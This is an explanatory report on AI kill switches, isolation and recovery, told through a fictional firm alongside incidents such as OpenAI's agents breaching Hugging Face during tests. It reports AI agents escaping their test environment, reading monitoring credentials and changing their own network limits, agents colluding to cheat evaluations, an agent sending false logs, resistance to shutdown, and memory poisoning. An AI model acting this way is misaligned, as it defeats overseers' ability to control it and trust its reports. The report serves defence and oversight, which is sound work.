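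### Cutting off Drift

A company has no authority to isolate systems that its supplier runs. The Drift incident of August 2025 is an example. Drift was an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, let those companies connect it to other services, most importantly Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. A company approved the connection once, and Drift's servers held a token for it from then on.

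The security company Mandiant found that intruders had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They then reached Drift's cloud servers and stole customers' tokens. According to Google's threat intelligence team, the intruders used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to copy data out of customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

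| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft, with Salesforce | All of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store |
| From 23 August | Customers, as they learned of the theft | Their other links to Salesloft, and any credentials in the stolen records |
| By 28 August | Google | Drift's tokens for Google email, and Drift's connection to Google's office software |
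| 28 August | Salesforce | Every connection to Salesloft's products |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Drift itself |

Salesloft and Salesforce were right to revoke every customer's token on 20 August without asking 700 companies for permission. But revoking access to Salesforce alone was too narrow, because the intruders had stolen Drift's store of tokens, which opened many services. Salesloft initially told customers that those who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. A week later, Google found that some of them were affected. Drift stayed online for 16 days after the first revocation.

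Customers joined the response late. The internet company Cloudflare reported that intruders had copied its support cases by 17 August, three days before the tokens stopped working, and that it heard about the theft on 23 August. It then searched the copied text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them, which neither Salesloft nor Salesforce could have done. It saw no sign that anyone had misused those 104 tokens.

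### What a customer can switch off

Any of Drift's customers could have disconnected it from their own Salesforce account at any time, but before the warning they had no particular reason to. They could also have limited the network addresses from which Salesforce would accept Drift's token. Okta had set such a limit and reported that it blocked an attempt to use its stolen token. But no customer could delete the tokens on Drift's servers, check whether the thief had taken them, or take Drift offline.

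The same division applies to most suppliers. If thieves break into Larkfield's model supplier, Larkfield can cancel the stolen ticket token itself, but it can't make the supplier search its servers. Larkfield also may not hear about the break-in for days.

Larkfield can settle some of this by contract. The contract should let the supplier revoke Larkfield's tokens without asking first, but require it to tell Larkfield within hours and provide a phone number that someone answers even on Sundays. A supplier with a dozen customers may agree to this, but a firm that pays a giant supplier $300 a month by credit card will have to accept the standard terms and rely on its own controls.

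If suppliers can isolate systems freely, a customer can also lose a working service because of a problem in a product it never bought. When Salesforce cut every connection to Salesloft on 28 August, companies that used Salesloft's other products lost those connections as well, and Salesforce didn't restore them until 7 September.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Governments can also force a supplier to disable its models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the US Commerce Department had used national security export controls, which limit what may go to foreigners.

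According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive required Anthropic to suspend access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, but Anthropic cut everyone off to be sure of complying. A supplier that doesn't know its users' nationalities can't block only foreign nationals. Responders on a flat network similarly lack a way to isolate only the compromised systems.

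Customers lost both models at once, late on a Friday. The directive covered only those two, so a company could keep working if its software was able to fall back on an older model. Some version of Fable was back in service by mid-July, when Hugging Face's responders tried to use it.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The law firm advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of people who use AI. Employers can easily break discrimination law by sorting staff by nationality. But a customer who could show that only permitted people used a model would at least give its supplier a reason not to cut off its access.

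### The AI Kill Switch Act and other US proposals

The Commerce Department was using a power designed for other purposes, but Congress is considering a bill that would create one for AI. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, on 23 July 2026. It has not become law.

Lieu's bill would apply to a company only if it meets all of these conditions:

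- It runs an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices, or runs a product that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to others, for example as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Personal, academic and non-commercial services would be exempt, and the government would update the definitions every year. TechTarget expects the revenue threshold to limit the bill to major developers and systems builders. Larkfield is far too small to be covered, but a large software company that builds on someone else's model might be.

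Covered companies would have to keep the separate shutdown abilities described earlier and report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Covered incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

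After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take action proportionate to the danger, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would act through the head of CISA and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. If it disobeyed, it could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

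The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and not answering would count as a refusal. A model could therefore be off for a week before the first review ended. The next step would be a federal appeals court. The bill gives customers no right to petition, although they might lose more in that week than the developer would.

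The bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out while taking a test. The government could answer that agents loose on the internet had left the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires, and it would probably have the stronger argument. The drafters presumably didn't have this case in mind, since the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

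Feldgoise and colleagues include Senate bill 5417 among recent proposals to require AI kill switches, but like Lieu's, it is only a bill. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) lists two more proposals, both from September: the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act, which Republican congressman Tom Kean introduced.

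California has so far only asked for advice on requiring a kill switch. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes in state law, including a way to require one. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the recommendations were due by 16 November and that Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier. The agencies must also advise on independent checks of AI companies' safety frameworks and on wider reporting of incidents.

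*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four advisers and describes a shutoff for the most advanced models as a proposal under consideration. The order doesn't require one yet, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The order binds state agencies but no companies.

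### The "stop" button in the EU AI Act

European Union law already requires a way to stop some AI systems, but for human oversight rather than for isolating compromised systems. Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state.

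This gives the switch to the person supervising the system, not to a government. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must provide the switch. It can build the switch into the system or specify measures for the customer to put in place.

Article 26 requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which amounts to a legal requirement for decision rights. If the companies have reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

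These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Larkfield's support agent is probably not high-risk. If Larkfield sold dental practices a tool for ranking applicants for receptionist jobs, it would become a provider of a high-risk system and would have to give them a stop button. The practices would have to decide who may press it.

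| Measure | Status | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive of 12 June 2026 | Anthropic complied the same day | Anthropic | Suspend foreign nationals' access to two models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Very large AI developers and companies that build on their models | Maintain shutdown abilities and obey federal orders |
| California's order of 18 September 2026 | Issued | State agencies | Recommend new laws |
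| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with a delay proposed | Providers of high-risk systems | Let human overseers stop the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Law, with the same delay proposed | Companies that use high-risk systems | Give trained people authority, and suspend risky use |

### Why US authorities can't simply cut the power

All these measures require the company to obey. If it won't or can't, the obvious last resort is to cut the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could legally do this quickly.

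They place a power cut at the bottom of a list of six responses, because it is the least precise and most expensive.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary network cut and revocation | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
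| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shutting down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| Forced network cut | Internet carriers and exchanges | Officials miss one route, or lack clear legal power |
| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent is also running abroad |

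Colgan and colleagues describe a mid-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it on rented space in a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments, while sending its owner false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version or the hardware. The scenario falls short of a world-ending threat, in which officials might ignore the law.

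Officials would first have to find the machines. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. Officials would then need legal authority, and Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. Even a successful order to the utility might achieve little, because data centres have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

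The earlier responses may also fail together. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the monitoring might be compromised, or officials might not agree in time that the system is out of control. A capable system could try to cause all of these failures by deceiving or threatening the people involved.

The example is invented and assumes that the agent stays on the same machines. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to new machines faster than officials can issue orders. Their legal conclusion is also specific to the United States. But their main criticism of current proposals seems right, which is that lawmakers have concentrated on who should decide to stop a system and much less on how anyone would carry out the decision. Lieu's bill does require companies to maintain the means to stop a system, but it would not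 cover the firm that runs the agent in the Brown example, because the firm is too small. A data centre's operator can still act voluntarily. It can usually switch off the servers from inside the building, including any on backup power, so its phone number is more useful to have than the utility's.

### For and against government shutdown powers

Supporters argue that a company may be slow to stop a profitable model, and that the public bears much of the harm if it waits. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as protection against catastrophic harm. Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026).

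A second argument concerns preparation. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) assessed what governments would need to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They rated some measures as ready, such as tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres. Others, such as chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use, lacked even working prototypes. They conclude that governments have to build these tools before an emergency, and should start tracking chips soon because it gets harder with time. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction a serious possibility, and they concede that such measures would greatly expand government authority over AI. The argument for preparation also applies to much smaller dangers.

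Critics worry about how officials would use the power, and the June order gave them grounds for concern. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that the government published no threshold or technical findings, and allowed no independent review or way to contest the order's scope. Anthropic says the only evidence it received was a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that also works on other public models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says Anthropic refused to fix it. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic considered the flaw too minor to fix, though Transformer thinks they can't be. The public has no way to find out.

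Lawfare reports a related argument by its senior editor Alan Rozenshtein that export controls are already a kill switch in practice, with serious due-process problems. His argument partly supports legislation such as Lieu's bill, which would at least define the incidents that justify an order, require a report to Congress and allow a court to review the decision. But a law would improve matters only if officials used it instead of export controls, and the bill doesn't stop them from using both.

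The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would cause disaster. That is overstated for a bill that allows throttling and suspending single accounts, but a sudden shutdown could do harm if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. The bill would require the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and a move to a backup or an earlier version of the model, when writing the rules on shutdown abilities. It doesn't expressly require the same when the Secretary issues an order.

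DW raises the opposite concern, that the bill would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. On balance, a narrow, reviewable power seems better than none, since the government has already shown that it will act without one. The power would be easier to defend if customers could also ask for a review.

### Preparing to lose the supplier

If Larkfield loses access to its model, its agents' requests start to fail, whether the cause is a government order, the supplier's own red button or an unpaid bill. McEachran warns that a shutoff could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. If Larkfield's agents had depended on Fable 5 in June, they would have stopped on Friday night, and on Monday two people would have faced 400 new tickets plus those from the weekend.

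The manual fallback Larkfield needs for its own red button would cover the urgent tickets. A second model could handle many of the others, but only if Larkfield has tested it, because instructions written for one model often work worse with another. Larkfield could run 200 old tickets through the second model, have a person mark the answers, and repeat the test whenever either model changes. It might find that the second model answers billing questions well but invents appointment times.

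The replacement shouldn't be vulnerable to the same cutoff. An older model from the same supplier would have been enough in June, but not if the supplier had gone offline. A single American order could apply to two American suppliers. A model with downloadable weights, running on hardware that Larkfield controls, is the hardest for anyone else to switch off, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused its requests. But it needs a suitable server and someone to maintain it, which may cost more than a small company wants to pay.

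TechTarget advises chief information officers to consider intervention capabilities in supplier contracts before any law requires it. Larkfield would want to know how much warning it would get, whether an earlier model would stay available, and whether it could still retrieve its records after a shutdown.

Larkfield should be wary of software that switches model suppliers automatically. If the engineer blocks a hijacked agent at the model gateway, such software may treat the block as an outage and connect the agent to the second model, allowing it to carry on. The engineer on call should decide whether to switch models, and the red button should block both models.

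## How the switch can fail or be misused

Larkfield's red button is a script with administrator access to a firewall, a database and four outside services. Like any program, it can have bugs, and that much access makes it worth attacking.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many of the world's websites and filters out attacks. On 5 December 2025 it was hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The filter had to inspect larger requests, so engineers began gradually raising its size limit across the network. An internal tool for testing new filter rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving rules quickly.

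Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff had used this switch several times before and that they followed the written procedure. But they had never used it on a rule with the action "execute", which makes the filter run another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule, as intended. Later code then tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist, and failed. Websites that used Cloudflare's standard rules on its older software returned error pages to almost every visitor. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

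The faulty code had been there for years. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes Cloudflare as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". That description is fair, although nobody was using the switch in an emergency at the time.

The kill switch took effect across the whole network within about a minute, with no gradual rollout. Engineers began undoing it 24 minutes later, at 09:11, and the reversal was just as quick. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing such outages, says that the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed.

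Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, and sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) quotes one of the company's proposed remedies, "Enabling more global kill switches for features". This was sensible, but every new switch is also new code that can fail. After December, Cloudflare decided to roll out configuration changes in stages and called near-instant changes "rarely necessary".

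A large company could apply the red button to one site first, wait 30 seconds, and let it continue automatically to the others unless it breaks a healthy system. At 30 actions a minute, an agent at another site could take 15 more actions during that pause. Larkfield has only one server for its agents, so it has to test the button on a copy beforehand.

### When the switch depends on what it cuts

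Cloudflare's staff and customers had also run into circular dependencies, where repairing one system requires another that has failed along with it. The November outage took down Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots. The login page of Cloudflare's control panel uses Turnstile, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings, including any they had planned to use to block an attack.

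Larkfield could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the engineer logs in to every console through the company's central login system, keeps the button's script at the code host and gets alarms by email. If an intruder takes over the login system, the engineer has to close it, which locks her out of everything else. If she closes the network from her desk, she may lose her own connection before the script has finished.

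She needs a second route that shares as little as possible with the first. She could keep the script on a laptop that stays off the company network, connect it through a mobile phone, and have emergency accounts at each outside firm that bypass the central login. Alarms should reach her by phone call. She and the directors also need a group chat that doesn't use company accounts. The emergency accounts would attract thieves, so they should only be able to cut access, and any use of them should alert the directors.

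Sharing an AI supplier causes similar problems. If the software that monitors Larkfield's agents uses the same model as the agents, a malicious ticket that compromises one may also compromise the other, and an outage at the supplier stops the monitoring. A supplier's safeguards can also hinder defenders, as they did at Hugging Face.

### Heartbeat signals

A heartbeat is a short message that a system sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. If Larkfield's monitoring software sends one every minute and the messages stop, the engineer knows not to take the lack of alarms as a sign that all is well.

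The switch can also work through a heartbeat, a regular message that agents must keep receiving to retain their access. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who suggests building this into data-centre chips. A chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. That would give enormous power to whoever sends the messages or can block them.

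Messages get lost, too. Suppose one in 1,000 goes missing at random. Larkfield's monitor sends 1,440 a day, so a rule that stops the agents after one missing message would stop them for no reason once or twice a day. Waiting for three missing messages in a row would make chance stops extremely rare, but it would give a compromised agent up to three more minutes, or 90 actions. In practice messages go missing in bunches, for instance when a router restarts, so there would be more false stops than calculated here.

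The heartbeat has to control something outside the agent. A credential broker could issue tokens that last three minutes and renew them only while the heartbeat continues. A stolen copy of a token would also expire within three minutes, if the outside services accept such short lifetimes.

### Fail-closed and fail-open

This kind of switch is fail-closed, meaning it blocks activity when the control itself stops working, whereas a fail-open design lets activity continue. The choice depends on whether temporarily losing the control is worse than temporarily losing the service.

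Larkfield's agents should fail closed, meaning that they should stop if the program that checks their outgoing requests crashes. Suppose it crashes for an hour, during which the support agent would handle 50 tickets. With one session in 10,000 compromised, the chance of a compromise in that hour is 0.5%. Each compromise would cost $2 million, so the expected loss from continuing to run without the checks is $10,000. Stopping the agents for the hour would cost about $5,000, if the $40,000 cost of isolating them is spread over an eight-hour day.

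Cloudflare's bot detection, which estimates how likely each visitor is to be a bot, should have failed open in November. When it broke, Cloudflare's software dropped the traffic. Cloudflare now thinks the software should have given visitors a default score and let them through. Customers would have had some unwanted bots on their websites for two hours, which is much better than having no visitors. The company also expected to let customers choose between failing open and failing closed for some services.

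Attackers can exploit both fail-open and fail-closed controls. Anyone who can crash a fail-open control can get past it, so it needs a loud alarm and a limit on how long it may stay open. Crashing a fail-closed control stops the business, so staff need a well-guarded way to override it.

### Stryker and the misuse of management systems

A management system is the software administrators use to control a company's machines, networks, accounts or agents. The red button works through this software, so an intruder who gets into it can use the same commands as the defenders.

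This appears to have happened on 11 March 2026 at Stryker, an American medical technology company. Many companies manage their laptops and phones with Microsoft's Intune, which can remotely erase lost devices. Cisco Talos, a security research group, thinks the attackers likely got into Stryker's Intune console, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. They then reportedly used the remote wipe to reset company devices. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that the attackers used Intune in the attack, which wiped data from thousands of devices.

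The reports are well supported, though the details of the method come from people outside Stryker. CISA (2026) issued an alert a week later about attacks that misuse "legitimate endpoint management software". It based the alert on the Stryker attack and had the company's help. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirm that an attack on its Microsoft environment disrupted orders, manufacturing and shipping.

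Accounts differ on whether the attackers used malware. Stryker at first found none, but on 23 March it reported a malicious file that let the attackers run commands and hide their activity. The US Justice Department calls the incident a destructive malware attack and says Iran's intelligence ministry used a website to claim credit for it. All of this could be true if the attackers used the file to hide and Intune to do the erasing.

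*Agency Asks Companies to Secure Microsoft Tool After Stryker Cyberattack* (Rebolledo, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the attack on Stryker delayed some surgeries. Stryker said that shipping delays had forced hospitals to reschedule some operations with personalised implants.

CISA recommends giving administrators only the permissions their jobs require, using phishing-resistant logins, and requiring a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions such as wiping devices. Larkfield can require that second approval and still let one engineer press the button alone at night if it separates the actions it can undo from those it can't. The engineer's emergency account could isolate machines and revoke credentials without approval, while erasing a machine or changing anyone's permissions would take two people. An intruder who controls two administrators' accounts could still approve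 his own request, so phishing-resistant logins matter as much as the second approval.

On 19 July, OpenAI's agents also read the credentials for the company's monitoring tool, one of its defences. OpenAI doesn't report that they used those credentials. But they used others from the same intrusion to create load balancers, which direct incoming traffic, in OpenAI's cloud account. This potentially opened part of its internal network to the internet.

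A firewall rule is useless as a switch if the isolated system can log in and change it. Larkfield should therefore keep all logins for the hosting company's console off the agents' server. OpenAI now expects models to attack "the control environment itself" and is adding controls to stop programs in its research environment from changing their own network boundaries.

### Staged alarms

An attacker who can't reach the button may still be able to trick the defenders into pressing it. The attacker could fake the signs of a serious intrusion on healthy machines on the company's busiest day of the year, hoping the company will shut down its own systems. A precautionary shutdown can do far more harm than the attack that prompts it, as happened when real ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline.

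Staged alarms also make real ones less informative. When two independent detectors flag one of Larkfield's sessions, there is a 96% chance that it is compromised. Now suppose that someone stages a double flag in one session out of 10,000, which is as often as real compromises happen. In 10,000 sessions, Larkfield would on average see 0.98 real double flags, 0.04 accidental ones and 1 staged one. The chance that a double flag is real would fall to

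0.98 / (0.98 + 0.04 + 1) = 49%

That is still ample reason to close the agents' segment, but it is below the 60% needed to justify closing the whole network, even when the only alternative is doing nothing. Before asking a director to approve closing the network, the engineer should look for signs of the intruder in records an outsider can't easily fake, such as the hosting company's traffic logs.

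Automatic isolation also needs a limit, so that an attacker can't disconnect large numbers of laptops by staging false alarms. For example, the software might be allowed to isolate only five laptops an hour without a person's approval. The limit would slow the response to real ransomware, so the software should page someone as soon as it reaches the limit.

### Keeping the switch outside the agent

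*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites research in which AI systems resisted shutdown. Stop messages can also fail for more ordinary reasons, as Summer Yue's did, so isolating an agent should not depend on its cooperation.

Hemingway's *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?* (2026) likewise recommends keeping the controls outside the agent's reasoning. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch does this by blocking the credentials an agent needs. Axios quotes MuleSoft's promise that its kill order "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

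### The case against kill switches

Some people think kill switches are the wrong tool altogether. In *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) writes, "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." This view rests mainly on three premises, about copies, detection and permissions.

**Copies may be running elsewhere.** Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that stopping an AI system worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Gruetzemacher adds that a hostile system might leave dormant copies that restart when the restrictions end. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* gives an idea of how many agents can be involved. Hugging Face couldn't have switched off any of them, because they ran on OpenAI's computers.

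But Larkfield doesn't have to stop every copy. To harm it, a copy needs a working credential or a security flaw, and revoking a credential shuts out every copy that uses it. Vermeer himself calls a local switch "probably technically trivial" and thinks local measures could be enough for the kind of incident seen so far. The premise is much stronger for an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping one might take several broad cuts and more coordination. Better tools would help the operator, and OpenAI is developing one that can halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task.

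**The harm may come before anyone detects it**, because monitoring misses a lot. According to Axios, Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 with 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight of them every time.

A switch can be worth having even when detection is poor, though it doesn't help against an attack that nobody notices. Suppose that Larkfield's monitoring misses half of all compromises and that each compromise does $2 million of damage, spread evenly over an hour. When the alarm works and the cut is complete after 15 minutes, Larkfield avoids $1.5 million of damage. The switch therefore saves an average of $750,000 per compromise, counting the ones that monitoring misses. The switch saves nothing if the agent can do all the damage in seconds.

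**Narrow permissions may do more than a switch.** This is the most convincing of the three, because permissions apply all the time and don't depend on an alarm or a decision. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that the whole escalation in the Hugging Face attack ran through one shared service with broader access than it needed.

Permissions can't prevent all misuse, though, because an agent that answers customers' questions has to read customer records and can always misuse some of them. Permanent barriers also fail. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a service they were allowed to use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems during testing. When an agent gets past its barriers, someone has to be able to stop it.

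The argument shows that a switch can't contain every incident and shouldn't be a company's main protection, but it doesn't show that a switch is useless. Much of the disagreement is about the word "switch". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that he would call it "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. That describes Larkfield's script reasonably well.

Vermeer's more worrying objection is that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch" even where building one is easy, because shutting down a system is expensive and helps competitors. Better engineering won't change those incentives. Giving staff advance permission to use the switch and protecting them from blame would help inside a company, but would do little about a board that doesn't want to lose a profitable product.

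### Testing the switch

Cloudflare's kill switch had worked several times before it caused an outage, so testing only the usual case isn't enough. Larkfield should copy its agents, give the copies separate test accounts, and press the button in as many situations as it can think of, such as when the agents are idle, when they are halfway through merging two customer accounts, when the central login system is down, or when a colleague has pressed the button a minute earlier.

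Each test should measure the time to full cut, which runs from pressing the button to the last action that succeeds with any of the old access. A separate computer can try a harmless action with each credential every five seconds and record when it last works. Larkfield's first test might go like this:

| Harmless action | Last success after pressing the button |
|---|---|
| Send a request to the model | 5 seconds |
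| Propose a code change | 20 seconds |
| Send an email | 50 seconds |
| Search the database over a connection opened earlier | 14 minutes |
| Read a ticket with a copy of the ticket token | 58 minutes |

The script would report success after one minute, but cutting off all access takes 58 minutes. The database connection stayed open until the engineer ended it by hand. The script never cancelled the ticket token, which stopped working only because it expired. The engineer also has to check for residual access that this test can't detect, such as emails already waiting in the provider's queue.

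A button that has worked in 12 monthly drills in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 successes in a row, that upper limit falls to 1%. Staff won't hold 300 drills, but software can run the script against the test copy every night and reach that number in ten months. Nightly runs would also catch faults introduced by changes to the system. OpenAI is adding automated probes to its research environment for much the same purpose.

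Nightly tests don't show whether people can use the button. Cloudflare planned more frequent training exercises after its outages so that every team would know the emergency procedures. Larkfield already has a reason to switch off its agents one morning a month, to practise answering tickets by hand, and it could start those mornings with a drill. Someone would ring the on-call engineer at home without warning and start a timer, and she would press the real button from the emergency laptop. The measured time should include the time she takes to find and charge the laptop.

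## Bringing isolated systems back

After Larkfield freezes its agents and cuts them off, somebody has to decide when to reconnect them. Like the decision to isolate, this one can come too early or too late. If Larkfield reconnects the agents too early, whatever the engineer missed can start again, as happened after OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat restores the conditions that made containment necessary. If Larkfield waits too long, dentists go without answers even though the system has been safe for days.

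Waiting helps only if someone is searching. Let p be the probability that something hostile remains, s the chance that another day's search would find it, D the loss it would cause after reconnection, and C the cost of another day offline. Another day is worthwhile when

p × s × D > C

Suppose p starts at 10%, a day's search finds half of what is there, and D is $2 million. Each day without the agents costs $40,000. If the search keeps finding nothing, p falls, and so does the value of searching further.

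| Day of searching | p at the start of the day | Expected loss avoided | Cost of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Second | 5.3% | $53,000 | $40,000 |
| Third | 2.7% | $27,000 | $40,000 |

Larkfield should search for two days and then start reconnecting. The figures are invented, but later searches usually find less because people look in the obvious places first. Closing the whole network might cost $3 million a day, so with D at $5 million, p × s would have to be above 60% to justify a day's closure. If Larkfield does close the whole network, it should therefore get the booking software running on clean servers first and leave the agents until later.

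### Rebuilding from a clean copy

The engineer first copies the frozen containers' memory and the server's disk, because rebuilding will erase both. She then uses the copies and the outside services' logs to identify every way in and every credential the agent or intruder used, along with any accounts, files or scheduled jobs left behind.

Larkfield has to look for other ways back in after it finds the first. According to OpenAI, the leftover material that let its agents regain administrator rights on 19 July included the key that signs access tokens for Artifactory, the shared package service. Anyone with that key could make a valid administrator token at any time without keeping a hidden program running, and deleting their accounts wouldn't have kept them out. Larkfield therefore has to replace signing keys as well as passwords and tokens. It should enter the new credentials only on the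 rebuilt server, because an intruder on the old one would steal them again.

The system has to be rebuilt from a copy made before the compromise, which may be older than people expect. Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments and prescriptions, shut down its systems on 21 February 2024 after a ransomware attack. PropertyCasualty360's *Senators blast UnitedHealth CEO for lackluster cybersecurity, monopoly* (2024) reports that the intruders had got in nine days earlier, so any backup from those nine days was suspect. Change Healthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, says it established a "safe restore date" and restored systems from clean backups.

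The software used for rebuilding can also be tampered with. In July, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted container image, the package from which a container starts, with one they controlled. Restarting a test machine could have installed the agents' version, though OpenAI found no sign that any machine had fetched it. An engineer following the recovery procedure could reinstall an attack this way. Larkfield should get its software from the original makers and check it against fingerprints stored elsewhere.

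Backups of the agent's own files need similar protection. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well backups could restore an agent's memory, instructions and configuration after an attacker had used the agent to corrupt them. Backups that the agent couldn't reach restored the files exactly in all eight attacks tested. Backups under the agent's own user account couldn't restore the files once the attack had destroyed those backups. Somebody still has to choose which backup to trust, and restoring it can undo legitimate work. In a related test that included one legitimate change after each backup, every successful restore lost that change.

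### Cleaning the agent's memory

Restoring clean software and settings is enough to clean an ordinary server, but an agent also acts on the text it reads. Even a perfectly rebuilt agent can read a hostile instruction in its old memory, a stored document or the ticket that caused the incident. Suppose Larkfield's support agent has saved a note telling it to copy billing replies to an outside address. If the engineer restores that note with the rest of the memory, the agent will start copying replies to that address again when the next billing question arrives.

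Asking the agent to clean up after itself is unreliable. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, planted harmful memories during ordinary tasks, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. They then gave each successfully poisoned agent a general instruction to repair its memory, without pointing to the bad entry. On average:

- 86.3% of the repairs removed or neutralised the harmful content.
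- 62.5% kept all the good memories the agent needed.
- 56.1% did both.

The most common failure was to delete too much. The share of complete repairs ranged from 21% to 93%. Both extremes used the same memory system, A-MEM, with different agent programs and models, so a company can't judge its own agent from a test of the memory product alone. The researchers ran each case only once per combination, so small differences mean little.

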